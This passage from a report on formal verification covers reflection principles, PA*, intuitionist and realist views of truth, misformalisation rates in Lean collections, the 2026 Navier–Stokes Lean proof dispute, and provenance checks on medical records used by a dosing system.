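2. $\Box S \to \Box(\Box S \to A)$, from line 1 by P1 and P2.
3. $\Box S \to (\Box\Box S \to \Box A)$, from line 2 by P2.
4. $\Box S \to \Box\Box S$, by P3.
5. $\Box S \to \Box A$, from lines 3 and 4.
6. $\Box S \to A$, from line 5 and the assumption that $T$ proves $\Box A \to A$.
7. $S$, from line 6 and the choice of $S$.
8. $\Box S$, from line 7 by P1.
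9. $A$, from lines 6 and 8.

So $T$ proves $A$. Gödel's second theorem follows when $A$ is $\bot$. The consistency statement $\neg\Box\bot$ is equivalent to $\Box\bot \to \bot$, so a theory that proved it would also prove $\bot$.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) applies the theorem, which also holds when $\Box$ means "the agent knows" under the same conditions, to agents that reason about themselves. An AI system that reasons in a logic of this kind cannot certify in general that its own conclusions are true. Engineers can still prove that a checker's code follows the rules of its logic, but proving that the logic and its axioms are consistent requires assumptions from outside them.

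### A consistent theory that proves a falsehood

PA* is the theory PA with the added axiom $\Box\bot$. Here $\Box$ means provability in PA, so the axiom means that PA is inconsistent.

If PA is consistent, so is PA*, which adds the axiom $\Box\bot$ to PA. A contradiction in PA* would yield a proof in PA of $\neg\Box\bot$, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. PA* also uses the same sound logical rules as PA. But it proves a falsehood about the natural numbers, namely that one of them codes a proof in PA of $0 = 1$.

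A program can go through the proofs of PA one by one and stop if it finds a proof of $0 = 1$. If PA is consistent, this program runs forever, but PA* proves that it stops. PA* also proves that the program is still running after one step, after two steps, and after any other number of steps you can write down. These theorems don't contradict each other, because a proof has finitely many lines and can use only finitely many of these facts.

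PA* is true in a different structure, which has the ordinary natural numbers followed by further, "infinite" elements. In this structure, one of the infinite elements counts as the code for a proof of $0 = 1$. Soundness guarantees that the theorems of PA* are true in this structure, but not that they are true of the ordinary numbers.

PA* is more troubling than the theory about gold toasters, because anyone can see that toasters are not gold, but no amount of running the program will refute PA*. An axiom audit would list the extra axiom, but someone would still have to notice that it is false.

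Even so, consistency guarantees that some theorems of PA* are true. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If it is false, some even number is a counterexample, and a finite calculation would show this. Any theory with basic arithmetic can reproduce that calculation, so it would be inconsistent if it also proved the conjecture. So if a consistent theory with basic arithmetic proves the conjecture, the conjecture is true, even if some of the theory's axioms are false.

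Consistency doesn't guarantee that a claim that something exists is true, as the example of the program that never stops shows. It helps if the certificate contains the thing claimed to exist. If somebody claims that a program stops after 5,000 steps, we can run it for 5,000 steps and check whether it has stopped.

### The trust that a reader adds

Someone who works through a short proof in PA and believes the axioms has a reason to believe the conclusion directly from them. But someone who only sees that a checker has accepted a million-step proof of $A$ learns that $A$ is provable. To conclude that $A$ is true, they also need $\Box A \to A$.

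Logicians call this schema a reflection principle. It needs a separate instance for each sentence $A$ because a theory of arithmetic has no formula that defines truth for its own language. If PA proves $A$, it also proves $\Box A \to A$, but only because it already proves $A$, so the implication gives the reader no independent assurance.

People who accept PA usually accept the whole schema. If they think the axioms are true and the rules preserve truth, it would be odd to doubt that the theorems are true. In 1939, Alan Turing studied what happens when one adds such principles to a theory, then does the same for the enlarged theory, and so on. Feferman (1991), in *Reflecting on incompleteness*, describes the results as larger and larger systems "whose acceptability is implicit in acceptance of the starting theory". Philosophers dispute how strong this implicit commitment is, though it does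 seem right that someone who trusts PA but not its theorems should explain why.

Adding a reflection principle makes our trust in a theory explicit but doesn't show whether that trust is deserved, though it occasionally exposes a bad theory. PA* proves its own inconsistency, because any proof of $0 = 1$ in PA is also a proof in PA*. If we add the reflection principle for PA*, the instance $\Box\bot \to \bot$ lets us derive $\bot$, so the extended theory is inconsistent. Nobody can therefore coherently hold that all the theorems of PA* are true. Most false theories about the world would pass this test, however, because they contain no claims about their own proofs.

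### Views on which proof makes a statement true

So far I have assumed that statements about numbers are true or false whether or not anyone can prove them. L. E. J. Brouwer, the Dutch mathematician who founded intuitionism, denied this. He held that mathematics consists of mental constructions, and that a statement becomes true when somebody carries out a construction that proves it. Jülich quotes his remark, "There are no non-experienced truths". For example, most mathematicians would agree that the claim "the digit 7 occurs infinitely often in the decimal expansion of $\pi$" is either true or false, though nobody knows which. For Brouwer it is neither until someone proves or refutes it.

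Whether a proof counts can depend on what "there exists" means. Constructivists, including intuitionists, read it as "we can construct", as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuitionism in Mathematics* explains. One example is the claim that there are irrational numbers $a$ and $b$ for which $a^b$ is rational. A well-known proof uses $c = \sqrt{2}^{\sqrt{2}}$. If $c$ is rational, $a = b = \sqrt{2}$ works. If $c$ is irrational, $a = c$ and $b = \sqrt{2}$ works, because $c^{\sqrt{2}} = 2$. Lean accepts this argument because its standard axioms imply that every statement is either true or false. An intuitionist rejects it because it doesn't settle which pair has the property.

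Intuitionists don't equate truth with derivability in a formal system. Brouwer thought of mathematics as an activity without language, which formal derivations could at best record. He would have rejected PA* because its added axiom amounts to a claim that there is a proof of $0 = 1$ in PA, and nobody has constructed one. So even Brouwer, who came closest to identifying truth with proof, wouldn't have accepted that a checker's approval makes a statement true.

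It also matters whether "there is a proof" means that we have one or that we could have one. In *Conceptions of truth in intuitionism*, Raatikainen calls these the actualist and possibilist views. On the actualist view, Fermat's Last Theorem was not true in 1950 and became true when Wiles proved it, which is hard to believe. On the possibilist view, it was true all along because a proof was always possible. But then something other than human activity must determine which proofs are possible, and this looks a lot like the independent mathematical reality that intuitionists wanted to do without. Raatikainen concludes that every account intuitionists have offered either has implausible consequences or is viciously circular.

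Michael Dummett reached similar conclusions by a different route, starting from language. He argued that we learn what a mathematical sentence means by learning when to assert it, and that we show we understand it by how we use it. Nobody, in his view, could show that they understand what it would be for a sentence to be true if its truth could never be detected. He concluded that proof, rather than truth in the realist's sense, has to be the central notion in a theory of meaning. Placek, in *Dummett's case for intuitionism*, describes this starting point as a marked break with the earlier intuitionists.

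Dag Prawitz developed the idea in detail and leaned towards the possibilist view that a proof can exist in a timeless sense before anyone finds it. In *Truth and proof in intuitionism*, Prawitz (2012) observes that normally nobody doubts that proof has to do with knowledge, while opinions differ about truth.

### The realist reply

In *Realism, Antirealism, Irrealism, Quasi-Realism*, the philosopher Crispin Wright describes realism as a mixture of modesty and presumption. He takes realism to be modest because it accepts that what people believe doesn't settle what is true. But it also presumes that we can still form the right concepts and discover much of the truth.

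A realist will answer Dummett that we don't learn sentences one at a time. We learn "even", "prime" and "sum" from cases we can check, and "every" from small collections, and we combine them to understand Goldbach's conjecture. Each even number either is the sum of two primes or isn't. The realist concludes that there either is an exception or isn't, even if nobody will ever know. The intuitionist objects to this last step because it extends a principle that works for finite collections to an infinite one. I don't think either side has an argument that the other must accept.

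The realist can also appeal to mathematical practice. Koss, in *Semantic and Mathematical Foundations for Intuitionism*, argues that the success of classical mathematics, both as a body of theory and as a tool, counts against Dummett's charge that its statements are systematically unintelligible. This seems a fairly strong reason to keep classical mathematics, but a weaker reason to think that mathematical truth is independent of proof, since much of applied mathematics might work just as well in a constructive version.

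Sundholm (2004) lists the difference between being true and appearing true among the truisms about truth. An anti-realist can respect this by distinguishing a genuine proof from an apparent one. When Lean's kernel accepted the fake disproof of the Collatz conjecture, Dummett and Prawitz would not have had to call the conjecture false, because a derivation that exploits a bug proves nothing. Realists and anti-realists can therefore agree that a checker's acceptance is only evidence of a proof.

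### Truth as ideal acceptability

In 1981 Hilary Putnam proposed an account of truth that applies to all subjects, including empirical ones. Roughly, a statement is true if it would be rational to accept it under ideal epistemic conditions. We can still be wrong on this account, because our actual conditions are rarely ideal. It also ties truth to what people could in principle have reason to believe.

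Wright (1998), in *Truth*, relays an objection that Alvin Plantinga raised in 1982 against accounts that define truth as what ideal investigators would accept under ideal conditions. On such an account, the statement "someone is investigating under ideal conditions" is true if those investigators would accept it. Presumably they would, since they would be well placed to notice their own situation. The statement is therefore true and ideal investigators exist somewhere, but a definition of truth shouldn't be able to prove that they do.

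Conversely, a claim may be true even if it would be irrational to accept it under ideal conditions. "Nobody ever investigates under ideal conditions" is very likely such a claim.

A defender of Putnam could exclude statements about the conditions of inquiry from the account. The exclusion matters little in arithmetic, because whether 91 is prime doesn't depend on who is looking, but it matters more for the loan applicant, whose ability to repay can be affected by the lender's verdict. The account then becomes a rule about which true statements we could discover, and a realist could accept that rule without agreeing that it explains what truth is. Putnam later gave up the account.

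### Claims outside mathematics

In the earlier example, an 80-year-old man's kidneys must clear at least 30 mL/min. For a realist, his actual clearance doesn't depend on the certificate, which is one piece of evidence about it. Putnam's account gives nearly the same result in practice. The ideal conditions in that account would include an accurate, recent blood test and probably a direct measurement of the man's clearance, so a valid calculation from a misread report wouldn't make the claim true.

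Brouwer's theory was about mathematics. Applied to kidneys, it would imply that a patient whom nobody had tested had neither adequate nor inadequate clearance, which is very implausible. Dummett's argument generalises better, with evidence replacing proof. Its odd consequences are mostly in cases where evidence is unobtainable. If a man died in 1950 and left no medical records, someone who follows Dummett may have to refuse to assert that his clearance that spring either was or wasn't above 30. For a living patient, however, evidence means a sound measurement, and the formula's output still isn't one.

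Jülich keeps Brouwer's demand for a witness, such as a proof or a certified bound, but writes, "I do not adopt Brouwer's mathematical conception of truth". On his view, if a new blood test makes a certificate lapse, only the entitlement lapses. If he had also kept Brouwer's theory of truth, a fact about the patient would lapse too.

Jülich borrows a helpful distinction from Mark van Atten, a philosopher who has written extensively on Brouwer. In an investigative procedure, the fact exists before anyone looks for it. In a generative procedure, carrying it out produces the basis for the claim. A blood test is investigative because it aims to find out something already true of the kidneys. Certification is generative in Jülich's sense. Even if the network would always have computed the same score, the system is not entitled to assert anything about it until it exhibits a witness. It therefore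 makes good sense to require a construction before the system may assert something, but much less sense to make the state of a patient's kidneys depend on one.

Jülich is not always so careful. Earlier in the same paper he writes that responsible AI must incorporate "an epistemic conception of truth", which sounds like Brouwer or Putnam. But he immediately explains this as rules for when a system may assert or deny a claim, and he later describes truth as an ideal by which public assertions are judged, one that cannot be reduced to warrant or consensus. Reading him as proposing only rules for assertion is more modest and easier to defend, since realists and anti-realists can both accept the same rule about certificates.

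## Translating claims into formal language and back

Suppose a bank wants proof that its software never lets an account go below zero. A programmer writes in Lean that for every balance $b$ and withdrawal $w$, if the software approves $w$, then $b - w \geq 0$. Lean accepts a proof of this statement. But the software has a bug and approves a withdrawal of £80 from an account that holds £50.

Lean is working correctly. The programmer declared $b$ and $w$ to be natural numbers, which in Lean start at 0, so subtraction stops at 0 and $50 - 80 = 0$. The inequality $b - w \geq 0$ therefore holds for any two natural numbers, whatever the software approves. With integers, $50 - 80$ would be $-30$ and the inequality would be false.

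The programmer has written a misformalisation, a formal statement that differs in meaning from the intended claim. Overlooking a number convention can cause this, as can leaving out an assumption. If the statement uses integers but omits the condition that the software approved the withdrawal, it is false even for bug-free software, because $w$ can then be larger than $b$.

The order of quantifiers matters too. "For every account there is a withdrawal limit that prevents an overdraft" is trivially true, because the limit can equal the balance. "There is a withdrawal limit that prevents an overdraft on every account" is much stronger, because a single empty account forces the limit to be 0 for all of them.

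An assumption can also be vacuous, meaning that nothing satisfies it. Suppose the software approves only withdrawals within a daily limit, and the programmer's model leaves that limit at 0. The modelled software then never approves any money, so the bank learns nothing from a proof that approved withdrawals are safe.

Formalizing a claim too weakly is much more dangerous than formalizing it too strongly, because the weak statement can be certified even when the original claim is false. A statement that is too strong is often false, so nobody manages to prove it and its author looks for the reason.

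Similar errors happen in research mathematics. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of the same name, hosted by Google DeepMind, in which contributors state research problems in Lean. One definition was meant to pick out polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, such as $x^2 + 3x + 1$, but it required an odd coefficient at every power of $x$. In this example, the coefficients of $x^3$ and all higher powers are 0, which is even. No polynomial met the definition, so Lean would have accepted a proof that every polynomial with odd coefficients equals 7. Another problem was whether certain graphs (networks of points and lines) exist, but the Lean version wrongly fixed the set of points in advance.

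### How often statements go wrong

Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, report 511 merged misformalisation fixes in this collection as of 2 October 2026, when it held 3,604 formalised statements, or about 14 fixes per 100 statements. This isn't quite an error rate, because one statement can need several fixes and nobody knows how many mistakes remain. The collection's own paper gives 291 fixes and 7,559 statements. The larger statement count includes thousands of simple tests and supporting results, and the two fix counts are presumably based on different definitions.

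The paper sorts its 291 cases by cause. In 252, the source was clear but the translator got it wrong. Of these, 140 were misrepresentations, such as a wrong quantifier or a missing hypothesis. Another 103 were oversights about how Lean represents numbers and other objects, and nine were syntax errors, such as a misplaced bracket. Of the remaining cases, 23 came from conventions the source left unstated and 16 from mistakes in the source.

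An audit of 100 statements from the collection gives a better idea of the rate. The auditors found 14 unfaithful statements, which they treat as a lower bound. Four were impossible to prove as stated and three were weaker than intended. The other seven had shifted slightly in meaning but were still valid problems, at least as hard as the originals. Those seven hardly matter for comparing AI provers, which is the purpose of the 100 statements, but someone relying on the result would have a correct proof of a slightly different claim.

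Careful experts also make such mistakes. Browning and colleagues spent ten months translating the main theorems of 50 papers into Lean by hand. The papers all came from the *Annals of Mathematics*, a top journal in pure mathematics. The team reviewed each statement in depth for missing hypotheses, wrong edge cases and departures from the paper, then ran audits with the AI models Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra. The audits found no mathematically significant problems for 32 papers and mistakes in the formalisation for 11. For the other 7, they found that the published theorem lacked an assumption and was false without it.

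The experts' review had therefore missed mistakes in at least 22% of the statements. These were also the easier ones to write, since 36 of the 50 were in the lowest of five grades of difficulty and none were in the top two. The error budget for the dosing system, earlier in this report, assumed a 5% chance of an unfaithful statement. At 22%, the guaranteed share of true outputs would fall from about 0.90 to 0.73. The real share for such a system should be higher, because a medical threshold is much easier to formalise than a theorem in number theory and some of the 11 mistakes may have made the statement impossible to prove, but the 5% assumption was not especially pessimistic.

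Bulk translation by AI can go much worse. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) quotes Lean users who inspected the results. Jack McCarthy looked at a book for which Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements, and could not find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent looked at algebraic geometry, where the system had proved about 60% of the book, and reported that these were exactly the results already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Both comments are informal and cover only part of the project, so they don't give an overall error rate. They do show that a project can produce many verified declarations and still include a book in which an inspector finds no accurately translated target statement.

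### Catching a mistranslation

A checker can compare two formal statements, but the original claim is in ordinary language, so nobody can prove outright that a translation is faithful. People use indirect checks instead, and each misses some errors. The table shows how five of these checks would perform on the bank's statement.

| Check | How it works | Result for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Back-translation | A model that hasn't seen the original claim puts the formal statement into English, and someone compares the two | Probably misses the error, because "the balance minus the withdrawal is at least zero" sounds right |
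| Round trip | A second translator turns that English into a new formal statement, and a prover tests whether the two formal statements are equivalent | Catches the error if the second translator chooses integers, but misses it if both choose natural numbers |
| Numerical test | Someone evaluates the formal expression for particular numbers | Catches the error, because $50 - 80$ gives 0 |
| Vacuity check | A prover looks for a case that meets all the assumptions | Misses the error, because the software does approve some withdrawals |
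| Removing an assumption | A prover tries to do without an assumption that ought to matter | Catches the error, because the proof doesn't need the software's approval |

Back-translation would do better at catching a changed quantifier or a dropped hypothesis, because these usually show up in the English. But Bastounis and colleagues point out that the translation back can be unfaithful, so it needs checking too. This check depends on the two translators making different mistakes, so using the same model in both directions weakens it, as with the repeated readings of contracts.

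*Formal Conjectures* relies heavily on tests. It encourages contributors to state and prove simple facts that should hold for each new definition. Tests and similar basic results make up 36.4% of the collection. The definition of odd coefficients would have failed the most obvious test, checking whether $x^2 + 3x + 1$ satisfies it.

They also run AlphaProof, an AI prover, on the open problems and inspect whatever it proves or disproves. Most of these results reveal misformalisations, which is unsurprising because a famous open problem that suddenly has a short proof was probably stated incorrectly. However, an unintended assumption does not always invalidate the result. The formal version of one problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős contained an unintended hypothesis, but the AI system that solved it never used that hypothesis, so the proof also covered the original problem.

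The AI audits of the *Annals* statements combined several of these methods. The model was prompted to compare the Lean version with the paper, test special cases, and look for an unexpectedly simple proof or disproof. Browning and colleagues reviewed the findings themselves before changing anything. They know of no further misformalisations since releasing the statements, and by 2 October outside teams had submitted accepted proofs of 40 of the 50. This gives some reassurance, since an accepted proof rules out a false statement, though it doesn't rule out one that is too weak.

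AI auditing doesn't always work this well. Meta's project also checked its translations for faithfulness and cheating, mainly with other AI systems, but the errors McCarthy reported still got through. One plausible reason is that Browning's auditors examined 50 statements that experts had already written carefully, and experts reviewed their findings.

### Reporting the result

Translating a correct formal result back into ordinary language can also introduce errors. In the earlier example of a patient who takes medicine A, which contains substance B, an AI system might use a logic solver to check whether the facts and rules could all be true if the patient were *not* exposed to B. The solver returns "unsatisfiable", meaning they could not, so the patient is exposed. A language model that misreads "unsatisfiable" as "no" will tell the doctor that the patient is not exposed. Rechecking the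 solver's certificate would not reveal this error, because the solver's result was correct.

The answer "satisfiable" is easy to misreport as well. It means the premises are compatible with the patient not being exposed. It doesn't establish that the patient is not exposed, so a model that reports this is making an unsupported claim. Since the solver has only a few possible answers, it seems safer to attach a fixed sentence to each one than to let a model write the report.

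Questions that ask for a value cause a different problem, because the answer can depend on the type of number used. *Formal Conjectures* gives the example of $1/2 \times 2$ in Lean. The answer is 1 if the numbers are rational, but 0 if they are natural numbers, because Lean's division of natural numbers drops the remainder and gives $1/2 = 0$. A system could prove either answer. The maintainers now declare the type of number in advance.

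Lean can't check whether an answer is informative. A system asked for the smallest number with some property could reply "the smallest number with that property" and supply a proof. Somebody who understands the question has to reject that answer.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

The best-known dispute about translation concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether a fluid that starts moving smoothly in three dimensions always continues to. The official problem description contains four statements, A to D, and a proof of any one of them would qualify for the prize. Under A and B the motion stays smooth, while under C and D it can break down, possibly with the help of a smooth outside force.

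On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of C and D in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). In its solution, a smooth force acts on a fluid that starts at rest. A vortex forms, spirals inwards and stretches, and its speed grows without limit in a finite time while its energy stays finite. About 10,000 AI agents working together found the proof some 88 hours after the effort began. GPT‑6 Astra then took 17 hours to produce and verify a version in Lean. OpenAI published the Lean code and a written proof, and said it did not intend to claim the prize.

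Mathematicians mostly accepted the result because of the Lean code. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), several who looked at the 166-page written proof found it virtually unreadable. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said that the Lean code had compiled as expected and that the community seemed to agree the proof was correct.

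This confidence depends on the Lean theorem being the right one. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* noted that people still have to confirm that a Lean statement is equivalent to what mathematicians set out to prove. There is good reason to think this one is, because OpenAI used the statement in *Formal Conjectures* and changed only technical details such as the notation. The people who wrote it had no proof whose success depended on the wording. The collection has needed hundreds of corrections, so the statement could still be wrong, but using it is much better than letting the same system write both the statement and the proof.

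Bastounis and colleagues, whose paper appeared online in October, asked whether the Lean proof also confirms the written one. They compared the proofs in detail at two points and found that they differed at both.

The first is in Lemma 8.6, which concerns functions on a torus, a square with its opposite edges glued together. An operator $N$ takes the derivative of a function in a fixed direction, and $N^{-1}$ undoes this. The lemma limits the size of $N^{-1}F$ and its derivatives, given the size of $F$ and its derivatives. The two versions are:

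$$\text{paper:}\quad \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \leq C_m\,\|F\|_{C^{m+4}}$$

$$\text{Lean:}\quad \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \leq K_m\,\|F\|_{C^{m+5}}$$

Here $\|F\|_{C^r}$ is the largest size that $F$ or any of its derivatives up to order $r$ reaches, and $C_m$ and $K_m$ are constants. To control $m$ derivatives of the result, the paper uses four additional derivatives of $F$. The Lean version uses five, so it proves a weaker result because it assumes more about $F$.

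The difference comes from how each proof adds up waves. $F$ can be written as a sum of waves, each with a frequency $k$ (a pair of whole numbers). If the first $m+4$ derivatives of $F$ are bounded, the wave at frequency $k$ has a size of at most roughly $|k|^{-(m+4)}$. Undoing $N$ can multiply this by about $|k|$, and taking $m$ derivatives multiplies it by up to about $|k|^m$, which leaves $|k|^{-3}$. The number of frequencies at a distance of about $r$ from zero is proportional to $r$, so the total behaves like the sum of $r \cdot r^{-3} = 1/r^2$, which is finite. The Lean proof uses an auxiliary result based on $|k|^{-4}$ instead, so it needs one more derivative of $F$ to be bounded.

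Bastounis and colleagues point out that Lean never checked the paper's estimate. They don't claim that the estimate is wrong, and nothing in this sketch suggests that it is.

The second difference is larger. One stage of the written proof shows that two solutions with the same starting conditions are identical, which requires bounding a term that involves the difference between their pressures. The written bound uses one measure of the difference between the two velocities, and the Lean bound also uses a measure of how steeply that difference varies from place to place. The Lean proof also takes a different route that avoids a theorem the paper cites from the literature.

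Bastounis and colleagues explain why this happens. An AI system typically drafts a Lean proof and revises it until Lean accepts it. Any valid proof of the theorem ends the process, whether or not it follows the written argument. If the written argument contains an error, the process even favors a proof that departs from it.

Lean can accept a translated proof even when the original is wrong. For example, a user gave GPT‑6 Astra a false proof that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \geq -1$. The proof factorised the polynomial as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, but at $x = 0$ the polynomial is 1 and this product is $-1$. When the user asked for the argument in Lean, the model used the correct factorisation, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and Lean accepted the result. Labelling the original proof "verified in Lean" would have misled anyone who saw it.

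None of this casts doubt on the theorem. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows it is correct, and they make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. They conclude that the written proof needs the same peer review as any other. News reports can easily miss the distinction between the theorem and its written proof. NPR, for example, cites the Lean code as the reason few mathematicians think the 166-page proof is wrong.

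In its only reply on record, OpenAI concedes most of the point. It says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. If so, the written proof has not itself been formally certified. Still, Bastounis and colleagues probably go too far in suggesting that a Lean proof of this kind may offer no confidence in the written argument. The Lean proof uses an estimate with five extra derivatives, while the written proof uses four. Smooth functions have derivatives of every order, so if the four-derivative estimate turned out to be wrong, there would be a decent chance of repairing the paper by using five. There is more reason for caution at the second point, where the two proofs use different methods.

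As of late November 2026, the theorem is widely believed but has not completed Clay's process. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that Clay said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried". Clay's rules require two years in print in a qualifying publication, followed by general acceptance among mathematicians.

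OpenAI's result also doesn't settle what happens without an outside force. On 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic posted a 79-page paper in which they claim a breakdown in that case too. They haven't yet released the numerical data that one key step requires, so nobody else can fully check the paper.

### Proofs that nobody has read

On the same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how far the count of prime numbers can differ from a standard estimate. He worked with the AI model Claude and published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. Their written material, more than 250,000 pages, has not been published. Since there is no published written proof to compare with the Lean code, the only question of faithfulness is whether the Lean statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis.

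The Lean and Mathlib communities certified "both the statement and the proof" a day later. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how they did it. Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. The communities put this statement in a separate file that depends only on Mathlib. Two independent tools then confirmed that the theorem at the end of the 17 million lines is exactly the one in the file. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, logged similar checks, including one confirming that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

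This is probably the best available way to handle a proof that is too long to read. People only have to understand the short statement and the definitions it uses, while machines check the proof. Mathlib's definitions are also easier to trust than new ones, because many people have already used them for other theorems, where a mistake would probably have caused trouble. However, mathematicians learn very little from such a certificate about why the primes behave as they do.

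A committee of five physicists took a similar approach to another OpenAI result, on Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the committee checked whether the Lean formalisation matched the problem. The members said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof.

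That article's headline is a loose translation of the result, which covers only the first half of the Clay problem, showing that the theory exists as a rigorous mathematical object. The result doesn't address the second half, the mass gap, which concerns whether the theory rules out massless particles. And physicists already trusted the theory because its predictions match experiments extremely well.

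### Whether faithful translation can be automated

Bastounis and colleagues argue that no program can translate faithfully in every case. Their example starts with a list of polynomials with whole-number coefficients. A textbook author picks a polynomial $p$ from the list and defines $n$ as the smallest natural number for which the equation

$$p(n, x_1, \dots, x_k) = 0$$

has no solution in natural numbers $x_1, \dots, x_k$. The author then sets $r = 1/(n+1)$ and remarks that $(r+1)^2 = r^2 + 2r + 1$.

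The algebra is trivial, but the remark only makes sense if such an $n$ exists. None exists for the polynomial $x_1 + x_2 - n$, because $x_1 = n$ and $x_2 = 0$ always give a solution. Lean's function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A translator who uses this function gets $n = 0$ and $r = 1$, and Lean accepts a proof about a number that the textbook left undefined.

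Bastounis and colleagues hold that a faithful translator should refuse to translate the remark when $n$ doesn't exist. The translator would therefore have to work out whether $n$ exists for every polynomial on the list. That is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops (the halting problem), which Alan Turing proved no program can do.

To see why, imagine a device that solves the halting problem. For any given $n$, we could write a program that tries all values of $x_1, \dots, x_k$ and stops if it finds a solution, then use the device to determine whether the program stops. We could do this for $n = 0, 1, 2$ and so on until we reach an $n$ without a solution. But if every $n$ has a solution, we would go on forever and never learn that no such $n$ exists. Bastounis and colleagues show that no other procedure would succeed either, for a suitable list and $k$ of at least 9.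 Their proof uses results that grew out of Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for a method to decide whether such equations have solutions. More elaborate examples are harder still, and there is no upper limit to the difficulty.

The result depends on requiring the translator to decide whether the textbook's definition works. The translator could instead include the existence of $n$ as an assumption in the formal statement and leave someone else to prove it. This would arguably be more faithful to the textbook, whose author took the existence of $n$ for granted. The translator could also abstain, and Bastounis and colleagues say that an AI translator will in many cases have to answer "I don't know".

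The theorem also gives little indication of how common mistakes will be in practice. Most recorded mistakes are wrong quantifiers, missing hypotheses and forgotten zeros, which careful readers and AI auditors can find. For example, a program can detect that a bank balance can be negative without solving the halting problem.

### Errors that formalising exposed

Sometimes the mistake is in the original. The *Annals* papers had passed peer review at one of the most demanding journals in mathematics, yet seven of them had a theorem that was false as printed, and human review turned up slips in two more. One theorem bounds a certain probability, which is always greater than 0, above by some quantity times $\log \ell$, where $\ell$ is a whole number. If $\ell = 1$, the logarithm is 0, so a positive number would have to be at most 0. The theorem needed the condition that $\ell$ is at least 2. Another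 theorem, about polynomials of degree $n$, fails for $n = 2$, and a third may fail at a single value of one of its variables. In one paper, the word "least" should have been "greatest".

Browning and colleagues describe essentially all of these slips as trivial. A specialist would correct most of them without noticing, but a prover would not. If someone adds the first theorem, exactly as printed, to a formal library as an axiom, the case $\ell = 1$ yields a contradiction, and the prover can then derive any statement.

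Formalising has also changed the questions that mathematicians ask. One of Erdős's problems concerns colouring an infinite graph so that no two connected points share a colour. The problem is whether there is a graph of a certain kind in which every subgraph of a given infinite size needs a countably infinite number of colours. Read literally, this is easy to refute, because removing all the lines from such a subgraph leaves one that needs only one colour. A 1968 paper had stated the problem with *at most* that many colours, but a 1969 paper left out the "at most". The discrepancy came to light through comments on a website about Erdős's problems and a trivial solution that AlphaProof found for a related reading.

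In another case, repeated attempts to write an Erdős problem in Lean showed that the problem needed several extra conditions, which the informal version now includes. *Formal Conjectures* regularly sends such corrections back to the sources of its problems.

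## Whether the premises meet the domain's standards of evidence

Suppose the blood test behind the 80-year-old man's certificate is three months old and showed 0.8 mg/dL of creatinine. A test this morning showed 1.8 mg/dL, which puts his clearance at 27.8 mL/min, below the limit of 30. That result hasn't reached the system, so the checker still accepts the certificate.

The old result is still a correct record of the man's creatinine three months ago, which was 0.8. The false premise is that it is 0.8 today, and it got in because the system ignored the date. An age limit, like the hospital's 48-hour rule, would have stopped the certificate, but the length of the limit matters. In an illustrative clinical example, Koomullil treats a patient's chart as current for 30 days, which would let through a three-week-old result, though kidneys can fail within days. Doctors have to judge how long a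 result stays good enough to use, because a proof about the formula can't determine that.

### What a check on a record can establish

Suppose the laboratory sends each result as a digitally signed file. The hospital can check the file's integrity (that nobody has altered it) by recomputing its hash, a short digital fingerprint. It can check the file's provenance (where it came from) by testing the signature against the laboratory's public key. Neither check shows that the man's creatinine is low enough today. The hospital has to interpret the record to tell whether it supports that claim, and the claim could still be wrong if the record doesn't match the level in his blood today.

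The three-month-old result passes the checks on integrity and provenance but gives little support to a claim about today. A fresh result can pass all three checks and still be wrong. If a nurse swaps two patients' tubes, the laboratory will accurately measure and sign a result that belongs to someone else. A correct value can also lose its valid signature if a clerk retypes it.

Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Beyond the Document*, describe their own company's file format, which delivers a report together with its source records, hashes and signatures. They recomputed the hashes in four such packages, and all of them matched. They point out that this shows the files agree with the package's list of contents, but doesn't validate the facts or the identity of whoever approved the report. They write, "A signature records what was issued; it does not make every statement true." They also note that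 an author's declaration of where material came from doesn't verify how the work was done.

Dates also need protection. *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, discusses the main technical standard for recording the origin of photos and videos. Security researchers found that the programs that write and check these records are consistent on the contents but not on the trusted timestamp. An attacker can exploit this inconsistency to cast doubt on a genuine record. In the dosing case, a wrong timestamp could do as much damage as a wrong number.

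### Unsupported claims and missing records

Koomullil has a language model score how strongly the retrieved passages support each claim in an answer and how strongly they contradict it. Each score has a threshold. A claim is "supported" if only the support score reaches its threshold, "contradicted" if only the contradiction score does, "contested" if both do, and "unknown" if neither does.

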